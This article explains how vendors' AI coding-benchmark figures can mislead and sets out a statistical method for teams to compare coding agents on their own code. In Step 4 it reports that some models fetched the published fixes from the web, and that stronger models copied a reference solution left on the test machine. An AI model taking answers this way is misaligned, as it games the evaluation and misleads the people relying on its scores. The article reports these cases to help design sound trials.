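| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8% | +2.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 73.8% | +0.3 |
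| FrontierCode 1.1, Extended | 64.5% | Claude Fable 5, 64.9% | −0.4 |
| FrontierCode 1.1, Main | 53.3% | Claude Fable 5, 53.5% | −0.2 |
| Internal database migration tasks | 63.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 57.8% | +6.1 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | Claude Opus 5, 68.1 | −1.1 |

Astra leads in three rows, and its lead is by far the largest on OpenAI's private tasks. OpenAI opened the announcement with charts of five benchmarks. Only Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra's best public result, also appears in the coding table.

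Independent testers didn't find a clear winner either. Epoch AI's combined index of software engineering benchmarks put Astra at 164 and Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). OpenAI left Fable 5.1's cell for the Coding Agent Index blank. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs that index, reported on 9 September that the two models tied for first place.

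### Which tasks count

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That score left out 23 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI could not run reliably on its own machines. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) lists all 23. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the other 477. On the full set, it would have scored about 71% if it had failed the missing tasks and 76% if it had solved them.

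Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares GPT-5's 74.9% with 73.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified page, Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but all 500 for later releases. On the full set, GPT-5 could therefore be nearly 3 points ahead of Haiku 4.5 or 2 points behind it.

The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI, which excludes 16 tasks from its own runs, calculated that dropping them would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on one public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. It puts the largest possible change at 3.2 points, for a model that solved every other task but none of those 16. Anyone with a rival's task-by-task results can use OpenAI's list to rescore that rival on the same 477 tasks.

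Safety filters are a newer reason that a model may be scored on only a subset of tasks. When the filters on Anthropic's Fable models block a request, a weaker model may answer instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 for this reason. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the weaker model took over 100% of the time, so any score would have measured that model instead of Fable 5.

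Testers handle blocked tasks in at least three ways:

- They leave them out. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2系列* (2026), OpenAI noted that Claude Fable 5.2's leaderboard score on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, excludes nine tasks that a fallback model completed.
- They count them as failures. Cursor gave GPT-5.4 a zero on five Terminal-Bench tasks that OpenAI's filters had refused.
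- They count the other model's answer. OpenAI did this for Fable 5.1 on a health benchmark, using Opus 5 for the requests that Anthropic refused.

Suppose filters block 10 of 100 tasks, the main model solves 50 of the other 90, and a fallback model solves 3 of the blocked ones. The score is 55.6% if the blocked tasks are left out, 50% if they count as failures, and 53% if the fallback model's answers are included.

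The rule can also exaggerate progress between versions. Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, notes that Anthropic reported 17.1% for Fable 5 and 31.4% for Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench, but that Fable 5 scored zero on any task where its safeguards intervened. Those blocked tasks account for part of the increase.

### Attempts, effort and instructions

SWE-bench's official leaderboard accepts many kinds of system, from a single agent working in a loop to systems that make several attempts and review them. The invented tool solves 60% of 200 tasks on its first attempt and 69% within four. If it makes four attempts and a reviewing model picks the right patch three quarters of the time on the tasks where the attempts disagree, it scores about 64%. The score is legitimate because the tool still submits one answer per task, but each answer takes four attempts and a review. Buyers get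 that result only if the product they install works the same way.

Vendors sometimes publish both single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Astra leads by about 30 points on either measure, but the gap would be 43 points if its four-attempt score were compared with Sol's single-attempt score.

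For the GPT-5.5 launch, OpenAI ran its models at the "xhigh" effort level. For Astra, it reported "the maximum at any effort". In both cases, it warned that its research setup might produce slightly different output from the product.

The effort setting can change which model looks better. In Jain's sealed tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.4% at low effort and 82.0% at max, while the older Opus 4.7 scored 80.5% at max. Depending on the effort used for Opus 4.8, a table of accurate scores could put the older model 6 points ahead or 1.5 points behind.

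A vendor may also choose a lower setting to show that its model is efficient. In June, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 had the highest score on FrontierCode "even at medium effort". When it launched Opus 4.7, Anthropic also raised the default effort in Claude Code to xhigh, so a team that upgraded changed the model and the setting at once and couldn't easily tell which had caused any difference in results.

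Extra instructions are easier to miss than effort levels. For GPT-5's run on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI added a short prompt telling the model to check its solutions thoroughly. It said the same prompt hadn't helped its older model, o3. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra a message asking it to avoid unrelated cleanup and excessive test files and to follow the project's conventions.

FrontierCode penalises unrelated edits, so such a message probably raises the score. OpenAI says that Codex users get a similar message and that it didn't optimise this one for the benchmark. The score is therefore a reasonable guide for developers who use Astra in Codex, but less so for those who use it in another harness. Astra and the best Claude model were only 0.2 points apart on the main set, so even a small benefit from the message could have changed which ranked higher.

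### Which rivals, and whose figures

A vendor's launch table can lack scores for competing models or leave out a competitor entirely. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* notes that several benchmarks in the announcement had no scores for competing models, which limited comparison. According to Vellum, Meta had reported 75.4% on DeepSWE for Muse Spark 1.3 in the same week that OpenAI reported 74.1% for Astra, but OpenAI's table didn't include Meta's model.

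In OpenAI's table, Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE by 1.4 points, but DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, too few to separate scores that close. In Artificial Analysis' own runs in Codex, Sol led 72% to 68%.

The source of the rivals' scores can also change the ranking. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives two Terminal-Bench scores for each rival. The rival's maker reported one, and the other comes from Cursor's harness or, for Anthropic's models, from Claude Code on the official leaderboard.

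| Model | Cursor's harness or official leaderboard | Maker's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.7% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.5% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.5% | 62.2% |

Composer 2 scores higher than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in the middle column, but lower than both on their makers' figures. Six of the seven rivals with two scores did better in their makers' reports, by 1.7 to 12.5 points. The refused tasks explain part of the gap for two of OpenAI's models. Cursor published both columns, so readers can see these differences, which a bar chart with one bar per model would have hidden.

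### Which chart

Vendors also choose whether to chart scores alone or scores against cost. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest, but OpenAI's models occupy most of the cost frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost. Anthropic would therefore look better in a chart of scores alone, and OpenAI in one that includes cost. The index covers more than coding, but vendors face the same choice with coding benchmarks.

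Reporting a gain as a relative change instead of in percentage points can also make it look bigger. Cursor describes Composer 2's result on Cursor's own benchmark as a 61% improvement over Composer 1. The score rose 23.3 points, from 38.0% to 61.3%. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it described a score of 88% on Aider polyglot, a code-editing benchmark, as a one-third reduction in errors compared with o3. OpenAI's table lists o3 at 79.6%, so the gain was 8.4 points.

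### The arithmetic of selection

A vendor that reports only its best result will appear to lead even if its tool is no better than its rival. Suppose two tools each have a true pass rate of 60%, and both run on five benchmarks of 200 tasks. If their scores vary independently, the gap between them on any one benchmark has a standard error of 4.9 points. The first tool's lead there is therefore a random number, centred on zero, that typically differs from it by a few points. With five benchmarks, the vendor gets five such numbers and can publish the largest. For five independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest is on average 1.163 standard errors above the mean, so the published lead averages 1.163 × 4.9, or about 5.7 points. The average grows with the number of benchmarks:

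| Benchmarks run | Average lead on the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 7.5 points |

With five benchmarks, the vendor has a 97% chance of leading on at least one. Its rival has the same chance, and 94% of the time each company can truthfully publish a benchmark on which it leads. A lead of 5 points or more appears on at least one benchmark in 57% of cases.

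Selecting the best result can even make the worse tool look better. If the vendor's tool is really 3 points worse than its rival on every benchmark, its best result will still put it ahead by about 2.7 points on average.

Larger benchmarks reduce the average best lead, which falls from 5.7 points to 3.0 with 731 tasks, the size of SWE-Bench Pro's public set. The lead also falls if the tools tend to solve the same tasks, because their scores then rise and fall together. Publishing all five results helps more, because the average of the five differences is centred on the true gap, which is zero here, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

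Benchmarks test different skills, so a vendor's best result may reflect a strength as well as luck. A buyer who needs that skill can give the result some weight, but it still overstates how good the tool is overall.

Reporting a tool's highest score across effort levels has a similar effect on a smaller scale. The invented tool's score varies by about 1.6 points between reruns. Even if its five effort levels performed equally well, reporting the best of the five scores would add about 1.8 points on average.

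### Internal benchmarks

OpenAI's Expert-SWE (Internal) contains coding tasks that OpenAI estimates would take a person a median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and said nothing about what the benchmark contains or how anyone had checked it.

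Outsiders can't check these scores, and without the number of tasks they can't judge whether the 4.6-point gap could be due to chance. If the two scores varied independently, the benchmark would need about 780 tasks for the gap to be twice its standard error. Fewer would be enough if both models attempted the same tasks, as they presumably did. OpenAI's September coding table for GPT-6 Astra has no Expert-SWE row, so the public can't follow progress on it.

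Anthropic published a chart for Opus 4.7 that plots scores on an internal coding evaluation against tokens used at each effort level. Ganhotra notes that the only comparison was with Anthropic's previous model. In the evaluation, the model works alone from a single prompt, and Anthropic cautions that the results may not represent token use in interactive coding.

Outsiders can't check the evaluation's scores, but they can check its claim that Opus 4.7 uses tokens more efficiently, because their bills show token use. Anthropic advises customers to measure this on their own work. It also discloses that the new model splits text differently, so the same input can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. At the same price per token, that input would cost up to 35% more.

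CursorBench is the best documented of the three. Its tasks come from real coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. The median task has a 390-character description and changes 181 lines, while tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual change 7 to 10. In one task, an engineer reports that a process fails even after its second and third attempts have succeeded, and the agent has to trace the error to a fault in another program that converts the code.

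Cursor describes how it builds the benchmark and publishes a few shortened examples, but keeps the tasks private, partly to avoid contamination. Outsiders therefore can't rerun it or look for faulty tests.

Cursor's own models have some advantages on CursorBench. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the harness that runs the benchmark and tracked its scores on CursorBench tasks during training. It also chose Composer 2's base model partly by how well candidates predicted Cursor's internal code, and the benchmark draws on work by Cursor's engineers.

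GPT-5.4 beat Composer 2 on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, by 63.9% to 61.3%. In the main comparison in Cursor's report, Composer 2 came second on CursorBench, third on Terminal-Bench and fifth on SWE-bench Multilingual. Its higher rank on CursorBench could come from an advantage on its maker's benchmark or from being better at the kind of work that CursorBench tests.

Other companies have started to cite CursorBench. Vellum reports that Anthropic included it in its launch table for Fable 5.1, which scored 73.4% against 67.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival's use of it suggests some trust, but Anthropic also had an obvious reason to include a benchmark on which its model scored higher.

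### What the labs say about memorisation

Memorisation is the bigger worry on public benchmarks, and Ganhotra quotes footnotes in which both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge it. In a footnote to the SWE-Bench Pro row of its GPT-5.5 table, OpenAI wrote that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic wrote that its memorisation checks had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual.

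OpenAI's warning appeared on a row where its model was losing, but it also applies to OpenAI's own score. Readers can't tell from either remark how much memorisation raised a score. To show this, a vendor would have to publish a second score without the flagged tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to do so when part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, and would hold private benchmarks to the same standard of disclosure.

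### Conflicts of interest, and what vendors contribute

Several companies, including Cursor and Cognition, sell coding agents and also run benchmarks that other vendors cite. OpenAI's launch announcements quoted a Cursor executive praising GPT-5.5 and a Cognition executive praising Astra. These relationships don't prove bias. Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, for example, put Astra slightly behind two Claude models on its main set.

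Vendors also pay for work that few others would fund. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified with the original benchmark's researchers and says it released the developers' notes on every task they reviewed. Those notes made it possible to sort tasks by difficulty, and the 45 hard tasks in Liu and Han's comparison of harnesses come from that sorting.

Vendors also see how people use coding tools. Cursor argues that public benchmarks concentrate on isolated bug fixes and describe each task in far more detail than developers do. Its figures support the second point. Task descriptions are 390 characters long in CursorBench, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it examined. A benchmark built from real requests may therefore predict usefulness better than a public one, although outsiders can't verify its scores.

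Sometimes a vendor publishes results that hurt its own product:

- Cursor reported that its own model had the largest leakage gap on SWE-Bench Pro.
- When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it conceded that the model trailed one it had not released to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) made this its headline. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gives the scores on SWE-Bench Pro as 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.
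- OpenAI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% on a test of recent software vulnerabilities was too low because of a limit on the number of turns. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which made Astra's 39.0% look less impressive.

These disclosures deserve some credit, but they may do the vendors little harm. Cursor's post recommends private benchmarks like its own, and Anthropic's comparison also advertised a stronger upcoming model.

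### Did OpenAI drop SWE-Bench Pro because it was losing?

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended SWE-Bench Pro. In April, GPT-5.5 trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on that benchmark by almost 6 points. In June, Fable 5 scored 80.3% against GPT-5.5's 58.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. The timing is consistent with OpenAI abandoning the benchmark because a rival had overtaken it, but doesn't establish the reason.

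OpenAI's stated reason is that its audit found about 30% of the tasks broken. OpenAI adds that faulty tests can distort safety decisions and research priorities as well as rankings. An outside auditor's warning against the benchmark in February supports OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had also published its April score when it was already behind.

The faults probably don't explain all of Anthropic's lead. In June, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 21.7 points, or about 159 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, Fable 5 would have to pass 159 more of those 219 or so tasks than GPT-5.5 for them alone to account for the gap, which seems unlikely. Leakage could explain part of it, because Jain found that GPT models generally gained less from open access than the newest Claude models did, although that test didn't include Fable 5.

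OpenAI had a good reason to drop the benchmark and probably a commercial interest in doing so. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task. Publishing those verdicts would help settle how much the faults mattered, because outsiders could then compare the two models on the sound tasks.

### Questions to put to a vendor's figure

A vendor should be able to answer most of these questions in a sentence or two:

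1. Which other benchmarks did you run, and where did a rival do better?
2. How many tasks does the score cover, which ones did you leave out, and how did you count refusals?
3. How many attempts did the tool get at each task, and how did you choose the answer that counted?
4. Which effort level did you use, and is it the product's default?
5. Did you run the rivals yourself, with the same instructions and limits, or did you copy their published scores?
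6. Which current rivals are missing from the table, and why?
7. How large is the lead compared with its standard error?
8. What does your score become without the tasks that your own checks flagged for memorisation?
9. If the benchmark is private, who wrote and checked the tasks, how many are there, and did you use any of them, or code from the same projects, while developing the model?

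## Running a comparison on your own code

A team that can't get answers to these questions can test the tools itself. Even honest published scores may not carry over to a company's own code. In 2025, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reported that GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the benchmark's public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. On tasks from private commercial code, GPT-5 solved 14.9% and Opus 4.1 solved 17.8%. The models' order reversed, although gaps this small could be chance.

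### Real-SWE and the limits of ten tasks

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that resembles a company trial. Specific Labs licensed private production code from real companies and built ten tasks on it. In one task, the tool has to fix invoice billing so that each business charges the right tax and exempt customers pay none. To do this, it must work with a test copy of a tax service and a ledger database. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task eight times, for 640 runs in all:

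| Model and harness | Runs passed, out of 80 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6, Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 13 | 16.2% |

The 80 runs cover only ten tasks. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the top score would be 5.4 points. If the tool either always or never solved each task, the 80 runs would hold no more information than ten, and the standard error would be 15.4 points. The true standard error lies between the two. A tool that always solves two tasks that a rival never solves gains 20 points from them, which is nearly the whole gap between the top and bottom of the table.

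GPT-5.6 Sol came last here with less than half of Astra's score, yet it beat Astra in Artificial Analysis' runs of DeepSWE. Sol may be worse at this kind of company code, or the ten tasks may have suited it badly by chance. A team's own trial needs more than ten tasks and a plan made before the first run.

### Step 1: State the decision

The plan should name the tools and settings under test, the measure that decides the result and the smallest lead that would change what the team does. Suppose a team gives its current agent 4,000 tasks a year, and each extra success saves a developer half an hour. A lead of one percentage point then means 40 more successes a year, which save 20 hours. If switching tools takes 300 hours of setup and training, the new tool needs a 15-point lead to save that much time within a year.

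That number determines how many tasks the trial needs and settles in advance whether a 4-point lead matters. Committing the plan to version control before the first run gives it a date that anyone can check.

### Step 2: Draw the tasks before running any tool

A team's finished work is the best source of tasks because each piece comes with a known solution and usually with tests. The team can list every pull request it merged in the last six months, exclude some by written rules (such as changes that only update a dependency) and pick tasks at random from the rest. If two thirds of the remaining pull requests are for the billing service, about two thirds of the tasks will be too. The pass rate then estimates how often a tool would succeed on the team's ordinary work.

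Public benchmarks often spread their tasks across many projects. DeepSWE, for example, has a median of one task per project, which limits the benefit of knowing a few projects well (AI Engineer, 2026, summarising a talk by James Shi of Datacurve). A company, by contrast, wants a tool that is good at the few projects it owns.

Tasks taken from past work can also favour the tool the team already uses. If Claude Code wrote many of the merged pull requests, the list includes tasks it is known to have solved, with tests that may depend on the names it chose. Dropping those tasks removes that advantage but leaves the ones developers chose to do themselves, which may be harder than average. The team can instead label the Claude Code tasks and report results with and without them to show how much they affect the comparison.

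Task wording should stay close to what developers typed. In *RealSWE*, a different project from Real-SWE, Lee (2026) found that 88% of real requests to coding agents contained a problem statement and little else, compared with 7% of the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. When Lee rewrote 381 tasks from those benchmarks in the style of real requests, the solve rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and their ranking could change.

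Lee also found that stating the desired behaviour and the reason for the change helped the models, while steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference. A team whose tickets lack the first two details should not add them for the trial, because the results would not reflect how the team works.

### Why not keep only the hard tasks?

If every tool solves most of the tasks, you may want to remove the ones that a leading model can solve. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* used this kind of filter. Its builders began with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt each task three times in each of two harnesses. They kept a task only if at most 6 of the 18 attempts succeeded, which left 1,311.

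This filter works against the models that took part in it. Suppose four equally good models each solve 60% of tasks, every time or never, and their strengths are unrelated. Three of them do the filtering. A task survives if no more than one of the three solves it:

- none of the three solves it: 0.4³ = 6.4% of tasks
- exactly one solves it: 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 28.8% of tasks

The filter keeps 35.2% of the tasks. Each filtering model is the only one of the filtering models to solve 9.6% of the original tasks, so it scores 9.6 / 35.2, or 27%, on the new benchmark. The fourth model still scores 60%, because its results weren't used in the filtering. Real models tend to fail on the same tasks, so the bias is smaller in practice, but in the same direction.

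The Harbor-Index results may contain some of this bias. Gemini 3.1 was in the filter and on the final leaderboard, where it scored 12.2% in its own harness. OpenAI's entry, GPT-5.5, was newer than the OpenAI model in the filter and led with 25.6%. Harbor-Index can still serve its stated purpose of collecting tasks that strong models fail, but it doesn't neutrally rank the models in the filter against newer ones. ExpertCrowd-SWE, a set of 100 tasks by practising engineers, has a similar weakness, because its author also chose final tasks that were hard for current frontier models.

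Choosing tasks that one tool solves and another doesn't causes a subtler version of the problem. Arjmandi had 256 tasks available, and only one of two vendors' tools had solved 24 of them. Those 24 were 9.4% of the available tasks but 30% of the final set of 80. The published pass rates imply that Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness had solved only 7 of the 24, and GPT-5.5 in Codex the other 17. The selection therefore slightly disadvantaged Anthropic's harness and favoured OpenAI's when Arjmandi compared each with deepagents, which had played no part in choosing the tasks. Anthropic's harness scored 1.25 points below deepagents and OpenAI's scored 1.25 points above, though gaps that small could easily be chance.

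Before running any tools, a team that wants harder tasks can ask developers to estimate how long each task would take a person. Liu and Han used such estimates to choose their 45 hard tasks. Keeping the easy tasks does little harm beyond the cost of running them.

### Step 3: Check each task's tests

Among the hardest candidates for Harbor-Index, human reviewers rejected about a third as broken. Tests from a company's own history will have faults too, and a few deliberately chosen patches expose most of them:

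| Patch given to the grader | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The original developer's solution | Pass |
| The old code, unchanged | Fail |
| An edit with no effect, such as a new comment | Fail |
| A correct solution with different names and structure | Pass |
| A lazy solution that handles only the ticket's example | Fail |

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) applied the first three checks to every task and added alternative, lazy or adversarial patches for nearly half of them. Running the grader several times on the same patch also shows whether any test passes or fails by chance. Arjmandi's checks caught a faulty reference solution before the scored runs began.

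Tests can depend on names that the task description doesn't give, and these hidden names need a separate search. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) audited SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones. In 25 of them, a test depended on a name or file path that the description didn't state and that a tool couldn't infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts without one. To confirm the cause, Ding removed a single hidden name from the reference solution, and in 126 of 128 cases the tests no longer compiled.

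The overall ranking stayed the same when Ding removed the affected tests, but scores within projects changed, and tools that happened to reproduce the original names gained. If a test requires a name that the ticket doesn't mention, a team can rewrite the test to call the program through its public interface. If that takes too long, the team can add one line to the ticket giving the name and leave the rest of the developer's wording unchanged.

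The checker should also record which tasks had the problem. About 30 of Arjmandi's 179 company tasks imported internal code by its exact name, but the study kept no list of them, so nobody could calculate whether those tasks favoured one harness.

### Step 4: Seal the environment

Liu and Han's first runs, which had web access, show how much this step matters. On public tasks, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Among the scored DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all the web-enabled scores, which would have made the comparison partly a measure of how readily each model searches the web.

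Fixes to private code aren't published, but the company's own systems contain them. The merged pull request is on the code server, and the discussion may be in the chat system or issue tracker. Many coding tools can connect to all three. The test machine should therefore have a copy of the code without later history, network access only to the model and the necessary software packages, and no company logins. A new account for each tool also removes any stored memory of the session in which a developer first solved the task.

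The copy of your code that you give the agent can contain the answer. Harbor-Index's builders found that one source benchmark had left the reference solution on the machine where the agent worked, and the stronger models had been copying it.

### Step 5: Fix versions and budgets

Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, so a trial should turn off automatic updates, record the version of every harness and use the model's dated name where the vendor offers one. Arjmandi's software also checked which model the provider was serving before each stage.

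All tools should run on identical machines. Microsoft (2026) describes a common case in which two colleagues run the same home-made test on their own computers and get different scores. Anthropic found that changing only the memory and processor allowance on Terminal-Bench can move a score by 6 points.

Limits on time and money should match what the team would tolerate in daily use. Harbor-Index instead sets most of its time limits at 1.2 to 1.5 times the fastest model's running time, which makes a slow but capable tool more likely to fail. A short rehearsal shows whether a limit is cutting off useful work. In Arjmandi's rehearsal on 14 tasks, a $4 limit per run was too low for Anthropic's harness on one codebase, so the study raised it to $8 before the scored runs.

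The plan also needs a rule for failed runs. A tool that crashes or runs out of time has failed the task, because its users would see the same thing. A run that ends because the tester's account ran out of credit doesn't measure the tool's performance and needs repeating. Arjmandi had to repeat 71 such runs. Whoever decides which runs to repeat should read the error log without knowing whether the patch passed, or unlucky failures will be repeated more often than lucky passes.

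### Step 6: Run every tool on the same tasks, several times

Every tool attempts every task, each time from a fresh copy of the code. Mixing the order so that all the tools run on the same days prevents a slow afternoon at one provider from affecting only one of them. Three runs per task is a reasonable default. Arjmandi's main stage of 800 runs cost about $1,400 at list prices. At that rate, running three tools three times each on 100 tasks, or 900 runs, would cost roughly $1,600.

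The trial should finish before anybody reads the scores. When a spending limit stopped Arjmandi's main stage partway, the four combinations of Opus and GPT-5.5 with their harnesses scored about 5 points higher than they did at the end. This was probably because slow runs, which fail more often, were still pending.

### Step 7: Grade blind

A tool's own report of success doesn't show that its work is correct. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports results from 1,750 attempts by four models on 50 tasks. One of the models submitted work in every attempt, but an outside check accepted only 44% of those submissions.

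Once the hidden tests have run, a person should read a sample of the patches that passed. METR found in 2025 that agents' working code often couldn't be used as it was, because it lacked tests, ignored formatting rules or was poorly written. The reviewer shouldn't know which tool wrote a patch, which means removing tool names from commit messages and comments, shuffling the order and mixing in some of the original human solutions. With 100 tasks and two tools, choosing one passing patch at random per tool for each task gives the reviewer at most 200 patches from the tools to read.

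Two reviewers should judge some of the same patches, and their raw rate of agreement can flatter them. In an example of Jarmak's, both reviewers accept 85 of 100 patches, both reject 5, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects. They agree on 90%. But each accepts 90% of patches, so two people accepting at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

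kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 0.44 suggests that the two reviewers are applying different standards, and they should settle them before grading the rest.

### Reading the result task by task

Suppose tools A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves** | 55 | 15 |
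| **A fails** | 7 | 23 |

Suppose tool A solves 70 of 100 tasks and tool B solves 62, so A leads by 8 points. Only the 22 tasks that just one tool solves help show which is better. A solves 15 of those and B solves 7. On the other 78, both tools succeed or both fail.

McNemar's exact test asks how surprising that split would be if the tools were equally good. Each disagreement would then be a fair coin toss, so the question becomes how often 22 tosses give a split of 15 to 7 or a more uneven one, in either direction. There are 2²² = 4,194,304 possible sequences of 22 tosses, and 280,600 of them contain at least 15 heads:

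p = 2 × 280,600 / 4,194,304 = 0.134

Two equal tools would produce a split at least this uneven about 13% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the trial hasn't shown that A is better. A split of 16 to 6 would give p = 0.052, and 17 to 5 would give p = 0.017. The p-value depends on how many tasks only one tool solved, as well as on the size of the lead. If A had solved 8 tasks that B failed, and B had solved none that A failed, A would have the same 8-point lead but p would be 0.008.

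The lead also has a standard error. With b tasks solved only by A, c solved only by B, and n tasks in all:

standard error of the lead = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

The standard error of the lead is √(22 − 0.64) / 100, or 4.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +17 points. If each tool had attempted a different set of 100 tasks, the standard error would have been 6.7 points. Using the same tasks removes much of the random variation that comes from one tool getting harder tasks than the other.

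Comparing four tools means testing six pairs, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's method, which Liu and Han use, corrects for this. The smallest of the six p-values has to be below 0.05 / 6, the next below 0.05 / 5 and so on, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

### How large a gap a trial can find

The number of tasks determines how small a gap a trial can detect. In Liu and Han's data, two runs with different harnesses disagreed on about 14% of tasks. At that rate, a trial of 45 tasks detects a lead of about 13 points only half the time. Even the largest possible lead would be detected less than four times in five, because a trial that size often produces fewer than six disagreements, too few to reach the 5% significance threshold even if one tool wins them all. With about 445 tasks, a trial detects a 5-point lead four times in five.

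A rough formula for planning uses g, the lead worth detecting, and d, the share of tasks on which the tools are likely to disagree. To find the lead four times in five:

tasks needed ≈ 7.8 × d / g²

The exact test needs somewhat more tasks, especially when the number is small. If the tools disagree on 22% of tasks, as A and B did, detecting an 8-point lead takes about 270 tasks, and a trial of 100 would miss it more often than not. The team in step 1 only needed to detect a 15-point lead, which takes about 76 tasks, so 100 leaves some margin.

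### Several runs of one task

Running the tools repeatedly doesn't add new tasks. Suppose A and B run five times each and every round gives the same 15 to 7 split. Counting the results as 500 separate tasks gives 110 disagreements, split 75 to 35, and a p of about 0.0002. That would be good evidence that A is better on these 100 tasks, but it wouldn't show that A is better on the team's next 100, because all the evidence comes from the same 22 tasks.

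The sound method computes one number per task, A's pass rate minus B's. If A passes a task in three runs out of three and B in one, the difference is +0.67. The average of the 100 differences is A's lead. To get a 95% interval for that lead, a program draws 100 tasks at random from the 100 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their differences. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. Arjmandi's intervals come from this procedure, called a bootstrap.

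A small formula shows what the extra runs buy. With n tasks and r runs per tool:

standard error² = (V_task + V_run / r) / n

V_run is the variation from rerunning the tools, and V_task is the variation that remains because some tasks suit one tool better. More runs shrink only V_run. In the example, the two add up to 0.214. If each tool changes its result on 13% of tasks when rerun, which was the median in Liu and Han's study, V_run is 0.13 and V_task is 0.084:

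| Design | Runs for two tools | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run | 200 | 4.6 points |
| 100 tasks, 3 runs | 600 | 3.6 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs | 1,000 | 3.3 points |
| 200 tasks, 1 run | 400 | 3.3 points |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 2.9 points |

Running 200 tasks once each is as informative as running 100 tasks five times each, and it takes 200 runs instead of 500. But a run costs a dollar or two, while preparing a sound task can take a developer hours, so running each task three to five times is often the cheaper way to gain some precision. After that, only adding tasks improves precision much.

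Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation between reruns on a larger scale, running each setup ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Even with temperature, the model's randomness setting, at zero, one model's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their analysis implies that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36. Those runs show only whether a tool does better on the same 500 tasks, so a buyer with other code still has to allow for V_task.

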